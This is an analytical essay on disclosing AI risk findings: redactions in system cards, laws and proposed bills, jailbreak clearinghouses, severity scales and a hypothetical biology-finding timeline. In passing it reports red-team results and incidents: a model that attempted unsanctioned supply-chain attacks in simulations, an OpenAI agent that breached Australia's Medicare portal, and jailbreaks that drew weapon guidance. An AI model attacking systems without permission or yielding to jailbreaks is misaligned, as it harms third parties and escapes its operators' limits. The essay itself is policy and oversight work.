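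Besides the disabled safeguards, UK AISI disclosed that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both conditions also make the result less alarming. Admitting the setup error was a particularly good sign, because it was embarrassing and leaving it out would have made the result look cleaner. Readers can see from these disclosures that the tests didn't measure how the public version of the model would do against a defended company.

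According to UK AISI, both models did original security research to get in. If that research uncovered flaws in real products, their makers should receive the details first.

UK AISI had already published an unfavorable result about the same developer, OpenAI, in September. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests of whether the model would attack targets without permission. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. Another AI model simulated every target, so no real systems were at risk. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI depends on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation, and the two still worked together on the December tests after this result was published.

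### Biology and nuclear results in system cards

AI companies publish most of their own findings in system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a new model. The same card can include quite a lot of detail about biology and almost none about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, includes test results on biological risks but not on nuclear ones. In one biology trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. According to the card, the NNSA tested the model for nuclear risks and shared only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish the results. OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024, did include scores on nuclear questions. But OpenAI had written the tests from unclassified information,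 and it warned that it couldn't assess every step of weapons development without the government's help.

The difference comes mainly from the law. Anthropic owns its biology results and can decide what to publish, while many of the facts needed to check a nuclear answer are Restricted Data. This could easily mislead a reader of the two cards, because OpenAI's card had more nuclear numbers, but Anthropic's model had been tested by people who could tell whether its answers were right.

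The NNSA could still let a company publish one more sentence, on whether a new model gave more help than the previous one and whether the safeguards had changed as a result. That would show the public whether the trend was getting worse while revealing almost nothing to a foreign weapons designer.

Biology results are only useful if the company explains how it got them. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a company should report about chemical and biological tests. The list includes:

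- which threat the test is meant to measure
- how the testers graded the answers
- which version of the model they used, and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities
- how much the results varied
- how people performed on the same test
- what result would have changed the company's conclusion

A hypothetical card might say only that a model "scored 60% on a virology test and does not pose a serious risk". The claim about risk looks doubtful if experts score 30% on that test, and more believable if they score 95%. The company could publish the experts' score without revealing any of the questions. The last item on the list is especially valuable because a company that names its threshold before testing can't easily explain away a bad result.

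STREAM can't make a company run good tests, and a company could fill in every item with selected results. But it makes missing information easier to spot. If ten model cards report how experts performed and the eleventh doesn't, readers will know to ask for those results.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. A company may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed information for five years.

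The duty to keep the unredacted text may matter more than the duty to explain the redactions. If a model later contributes to a disaster, investigators could compare what the company knew with what it published. This gives executives a reason to be careful about redactions that would look bad to them.

The weakness of the redaction rule is that it applies only to documents the company must publish, and the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A company that leaves out its sample size or the details of a failed test may not have legally redacted anything, so it would not have to explain the omission. California separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But Anthropic's phrase about "a factor of 2" shows how much a literally accurate sentence can leave out, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that such a sentence is false.

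New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's approach, including on redactions. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

The European Union distinguishes more clearly between what the regulator and the public see. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove material from it to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information.

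This arrangement deals with trade secrets better than California's does, because someone with legal powers reads the unredacted version. But a company may redact even the AI Office's copy if national security law requires it to. If the NSA found a weakness in an American model and classified it, the company's cleared staff couldn't include it in the report to the AI Office. European officials might receive a report that looked complete but lacked the most serious finding.

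### Auditors under the White House Accord

The US government has no general law like these, but AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31.

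An auditor could regularly do for every major company what METR did for one. But the companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them, so an auditor may hesitate to criticize a client, as accountants sometimes have. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the first auditors will start work before they know what standards to apply.

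Auditors should have a right, like the one METR negotiated with Anthropic, to say publicly that a company removed something and that the removal affects the conclusion. This contract term would help readers of redacted reports most. Without it, an audit could make matters worse, because a company could cite its auditor while a nondisclosure agreement kept the auditor from objecting.

### Security, trade secrets and reputation

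A skeptic will say that companies use security as an excuse to hide trade secrets and embarrassments, and the METR assessment gives this objection some support. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts was to keep rivals from speeding up, not to stop attackers. Slowing rivals protects its business as well as any safety interest in a slower race. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the cuts left outsiders less able to verify METR's conclusions, but defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors.

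Both reasons may be sincere. If a rival learned how Anthropic had sped up its research, the whole industry might move faster, including companies with weaker safeguards. But the safety and commercial reasons justify the same redaction, so nobody can tell from the result which one was decisive. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. It's unclear whether this made the company more or less inclined to redact, because investors might welcome news of faster research that would alarm a regulator.

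There is also evidence against the skeptic. Anthropic voluntarily let METR in and allowed it to tell readers how much was missing. Anthropic also volunteered some bad news in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had failed to notice earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring for this reason, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". A company that admits an embarrassing mistake is probably more honest than one that admits none, but it may still have made others that it hasn't disclosed.

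Labeling each cut with its actual reason would make abuse harder. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the company removed | Its stated reason | What an outside reader could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt that got past a filter | Misuse | The cut doesn't affect the result and can end once the company fixes the filter |
| A faster way of training models | Trade secret | The cut affects the conclusion, so a regulator should see the full text |
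| The fact that staff ignored an alert for three weeks | Security | The reason doesn't fit, because an attacker would gain nothing from this |

The outside reader wouldn't have to reveal the secret in any of these cases. The company might still refuse to restore the passage about the alert, but a reviewer would already have said publicly that its reason was poor. METR's agreement with Anthropic provided only part of this kind of review. METR could say whether a redaction mattered, and it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

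Forcing companies to disclose more may also discourage them from looking for risks, since a company that must publish every bad result can protect itself by running fewer tests. METR raised this concern in 2025 when it proposed rules for what developers should share about risk, according to PulseAugur's summary of the proposal. METR suggested sharing the most sensitive material only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

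Congress could use the same approach for the evidence missing from the November assessment. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal. Lawmakers could then read the analysis of bottlenecks in private, and rival developers would not see it unless someone leaked it.

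## Who should receive a finding, and when

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. The security field calls this coordinated vulnerability disclosure and has about 30 years of experience with it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why the practice doesn't transfer easily to AI. Users expect a model to make some mistakes, so a report of one bad answer is of little use unless it describes a repeatable way to get more. Companies also change their hosted models without users noticing, and after a repair nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem.

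Cattell and colleagues propose that an independent panel settle disputes about whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic and the government had no such panel in June 2026, when they disagreed about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Other proposals focus on who should receive a report first and whom that recipient should tell.

### A government coordinator

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single government office to receive reports of dangerous AI abilities. Anyone who discovers such an ability could report it, including the developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The office, called the coordinator, would pass serious reports to a working group of agencies that deals with that kind of danger. The paper suggests that the health department lead on biological weapons, CISA on cyberattacks and the NNSA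 on nuclear weapons. Each group would work with the people who can reduce the danger, such as AI companies, utilities and DNA suppliers. The coordinator would handle abilities that no agency is responsible for, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

Reports of dangerous capabilities are meant to give defenders as much time as possible before those capabilities become public. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require such reports from developers of the most advanced models. The reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing system.

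In one of their hypothetical cases, outside researchers discover that a new version of an AI tool for designing viruses produces many more workable designs than the last. The working group checks the finding in a government laboratory, asks the developer to restrict access, and helps DNA suppliers improve their screening. By contrast, the Microsoft researchers whose protein designs evaded DNA screening in 2023 had to find the right people to tell on their own.

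*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting reports by the kind of information in them. Developers would tell only the government about their training methods and upcoming models. They would share test results, incidents and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own, and it could hide its name from rivals but not from the government.

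That condition gives companies a reason to take part, but it also withholds warnings from developers that may need them. If a jailbreak works on seven companies' models and only six of the companies contribute, the seventh company's users are in just as much danger as the others. The categories are also too broad for the most hazardous material. Under the biology list, rivals and outside experts should receive evidence that a model can explain how to make a pathogen. They could safely receive the model's score, but not the transcripts of its answers.

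### Nondisclosure agreements and a private clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that independent researchers often have no good way to report a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. The email included redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

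OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but the researchers must first sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without its consent. A researcher who signs may therefore be unable to tell a government about a jailbreak or warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

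The quoted terms are strong evidence of what researchers may not do without permission, but they don't show how often the companies refuse it. Anthropic's practice suggests that it doesn't always need such strict terms. After the Fable 5 suspension, it opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. The company could reasonably be stricter about biology, where a leaked answer might stay dangerous for decades. That is a reason to protect the prompts and answers, but it doesn't justify permanent silence about the jailbreak's existence.

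Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their agreements now and support an independent clearinghouse later. Researchers would send it jailbreaks that work on released models. The clearinghouse would grade them on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the companies limited time for repairs. After that, the researcher could publish with the clearinghouse's help and collect a reward funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model and how long the repairs took.

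Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify how long a jailbreak should stay under embargo. Google disputes that jailbreaks can be handled like ordinary software flaws, saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given only a few examples. Both sides could be right about different jailbreaks, in which case a fixed embargo would be too short for some and needlessly long for others.

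### FLARE-AI and a common severity scale

Part of this clearinghouse already exists. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a paper in which 34 experts called for legal protection for researchers and a shared reporting system. In summer 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), 49 experts from 32 organisations helped to develop it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper that describes the tool, examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that researchers often didn't know what to report or where, and that the organisations that received reports rarely shared them.

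A researcher fills in one form, which FLARE-AI can send to several recipients, including the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software repairs between companies since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's experts review each report and, if it deserves action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number so that the product's users can check whether they are affected. FLARE-AI can't make a company respond, but it makes a company's silence harder to explain because CERT/CC would also know about the report.

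A coordinator also needs some way to decide which reports are urgent. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting in June has four criteria:

- **Capability gain.** How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- **Breadth.** How many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
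- **Discoverability.** How easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

On this scale, the answers that Amazon obtained from Fable 5 would score low for capability gain if Anthropic's tests correctly showed that weaker models gave the same answers. Officials who thought the technique could unlock more would have scored it higher. Using the scale wouldn't have settled the dispute, but both sides would have known that they disagreed about the first criterion.

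Discoverability can also change suddenly. A jailbreak that only a specialist could devise scores low until someone posts it online, so a coordinator would have to keep updating the score. This criterion is a good reason to keep the technique secret for a while, but not to conceal that a serious jailbreak exists. The version the partners later published covers only cyber jailbreaks.

### What the bills of 2026 would require

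Several bills in Congress would make some reporting compulsory. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) summarizes its reporting rules. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only internally. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports too, which would make it harder for one administration to suppress a finding but would also increase the number of offices that could leak it.

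Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks. They could redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or "risk-prevention mechanisms". It would be reasonable to use the last of these to withhold how a filter works, but a company might also use it to hide how often the filter fails.

Another bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report certain behavior by their models, such as attempts to deceive evaluators or get around safeguards. The seven days would begin when the developer knows or reasonably believes that the behavior occurred.

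Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

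Imminent danger is a poor threshold for reporting a finding. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen poses no imminent danger before it is released, but that is when a warning is most useful. Congress could reasonably require strong evidence before the government blocks a model and much weaker evidence before an evaluator has to report one.

Critics focused on other weaknesses. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Department itself suspend a model in an emergency. Both proposals would override state laws such as California's SB 53, so what the public could read would depend much more on the federal rules.

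Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He added that the draft didn't include everything the company ultimately wanted in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

All these duties require companies and evaluators to report to the government. If the NSA tested a developer's model and found it dangerous, none of them would require the agency to tell the developer.

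### Would one coordinator become a target or a bottleneck?

The working groups may be a bigger security problem than a central office that holds every report of a dangerous AI ability, though such an office would be an obvious target for spies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sending a report to a whole group at once, perhaps by mailing list. Their biology group has a lead department and 11 other members, and up to five more agencies could join. If each of those 17 recipients had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking a report in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 16%, a level of risk that a central office would reach only if it were very careless.

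The coordinator could reduce both risks by telling the group only that an ability exists and how dangerous it is. The people who found it would keep the hazardous details, and the coordinator would record who had them. An agency that needed a transcript could ask for it and explain why.

Delay is harder to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that an office with 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, or at most about four every working day. That might be enough for reports of new abilities, which are fairly rare, but not for jailbreaks. In research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, simple combinations of public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. One such project could take up a large part of the office's capacity for the year. CERT/CC already has too few analysts for the software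 flaws it receives through the government's Gold Eagle program, so adding AI reports without more staff would probably make both queues longer.

A bottleneck at the coordinator does the most harm if nobody may act until the coordinator replies. The proposal avoids this by also allowing people to share information directly, so a tester who finds a jailbreak should be able to tell the developer and the coordinator on the same day.

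### Should an intelligence agency run it?

The best argument for putting the coordinator in an intelligence agency is that it could read every finding, including classified ones. Its staff would have clearances and secure computers, and would know whether a foreign government was already using a technique. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a private clearinghouse could hire faster, partly because its staff might not need clearances. But staff without clearances couldn't handle classified findings.

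Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient should have: good information security, technical skill, the authority to respond, and independence. The NSA probably has the strongest information security and technical skill of any US agency, at least for cyber findings. It is weak on independence because it might want to use a jailbreak it receives. Many independent researchers also wouldn't send a report to a spy agency, and researchers in other countries would have even more reason to refuse.

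O'Brien and colleagues considered four government bodies that could receive findings, none of them an intelligence agency: the office that is now CAISI, the export control bureau, CISA and the Energy Department. As of December 2026, each has a serious drawback. CAISI is small and has kept losing its leaders, the export control bureau can punish the companies that report to it, CISA has lost many staff, and the Energy Department has little experience with ordinary software companies. A civilian office with a small cleared team still seems a better choice than the NSA, because Congress can add staff and clearances more easily than it can remove the NSA's interest in hacking.

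### Should deadlines force disclosure?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government didn't learn about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

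This delay is good evidence for a deadline to notify victims, but how much a deadline would have helped depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it knew in June, a seven-day rule would have brought the warning forward by about two months or more. If it found out only in September, Australia would have benefited more from a rule requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents. A report to the Commerce Department wouldn't have reached Australia unless American officials passed it on, so a reporting law should require the company to tell the victim as well as the regulator.

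A capability finding comes before anyone has been harmed, so nobody outside will notice if it arrives late, which makes a deadline more important. Short deadlines are practical in other fields. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2022 law that sets a 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and federal guidelines that give agencies one hour. The concern is that rushed reports are often wrong, as with the biosecurity board's first recommendation on bird flu. A first report could therefore state only what the testers saw and how confident they are, with the full analysis due a few weeks later.

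A deadline for publication is much riskier. Software researchers can threaten to publish a flaw because the maker can usually repair it in time. If a biologist published a pathogen protocol because a company had missed a deadline, the public would suffer for the company's mistake. For biology, the deadline should apply only to disclosing that the danger exists and how severe it is. Companies could ask an independent reviewer for more time but would have to give a reason, whereas under current nondisclosure agreements the researcher has to ask for permission to speak.

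### Does reporting create liability?

If a company records a danger and then fails to prevent it, the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", according to legal scholars quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Kolt and colleagues share METR's concern that compulsory disclosure may discourage thorough testing. Testers also face legal risks. Someone who checks a model's recipe for an illegal drug by making the drug may commit a crime, and researchers who try to get harmful answers from a model usually break the company's terms of use.

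However, a company doesn't remove its risk by staying silent. Barton-Cooper still has the October 2025 email to xAI. If someone later used that jailbreak to hurt people, a court might well consider an ignored warning worse than one the company investigated.

The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a law that protects people from legal consequences if they report in good faith. People disagree about how much it should cover. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI later withdrew its support. A narrower law could prevent plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them sue if the company failed to fix the model. That would remove most of the penalty for reporting without protecting a company that reports a danger and then does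 nothing.

### A biological finding on days 1, 30 and 180

Suppose CAISI and the health department test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. They ask novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. 4 of 20 succeed with only the internet, and 13 of 20 succeed with both the internet and the model. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 trials. The testers confirm the result on day 1. The developer plans to release the model on day 60 and keep its weights closed.

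Most of the proposals don't fit this case. The private clearinghouse would accept reports only about released models. Kolt and colleagues mainly describe developers reporting to the government, while here the government has to inform the developer. The severity scale rates jailbreaks, and this case doesn't involve one. The design by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest because it includes government testers among the people who report. The routes below start from that design but treat each part of the finding separately.

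| Part | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The developer, the coordinator and the health department | Other leading developers, UK AISI and DNA suppliers | The public, if it hasn't already been told at release |
| Severity | The same three, with full figures | Other developers and UK AISI with full figures; DNA suppliers in general terms | The public, with figures and test conditions |
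| Elicitation | The developer's safeguards team | An independent evaluator, to repeat the test | Other evaluators, as a general description |
| Hazardous content | The testers and a few government biologists | Nobody new | Nobody new, unless a reviewer approves a request |
| Remedy | The developer, as a list of what the safeguards must block | Other developers, with advice on similar safeguards | The public, with the changes made and the results of a retest |

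The developer should hear about the finding on day 1 under almost any reasonable policy, since it has 60 days to repair the model. Classification could still prevent this, because the government produced the finding. The officials should decide before the test which parts of the finding they will keep unclassified. They could then send the developer's uncleared engineers the score, a description of the method and a list of warning signs on day 1.

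People could reasonably disagree about whether those engineers also need the transcripts. The transcripts would probably help them build a better filter sooner, but they might contain a usable protocol, and a leak couldn't be undone. The NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators suggests that engineers can build a useful filter without such details, so it makes sense to give them a list of indicators first and release transcripts only if the filter fails a retest. If the testers used the company's servers, it may already have the transcripts, and the task is then to restrict who can open them.

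It is harder to decide when to tell rival developers. Their next models may have the same ability, which is a reason to tell them on day 1. But telling them would also reveal how advanced a competitor's unreleased model was, and more people would know that it was worth stealing. Waiting until day 30 gives the tested model's developer time to secure it. If a rival planned to release a similar model on day 10, the coordinator should warn that rival immediately, without naming the company whose model was tested.

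The date for telling the public is the most debatable. Someone who puts accountability first would announce the finding by day 30, so that legislators could question the release before it happened. Someone more worried about theft would wait until the safeguards had passed a retest. Day 60 is a sensible compromise, because people are then deciding whether to use the model and attackers can start testing it themselves. Day 180 is the deadline if the developer cancels the release but keeps using the model internally. By then, open-weight models may have a similar ability, if they catch up in biology as quickly as they have in cyber tasks. If they catch up sooner, for example on day 120, the public should be told then.

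If the developer planned to release the weights, it would have to make the repair before day 60. In that case, the coordinator should bring in the independent evaluator within days of the finding. The developer should postpone the release until the evaluator has tried to restore the dangerous ability and failed. Some people would still oppose the release, because an attacker with the weights could keep trying for years.
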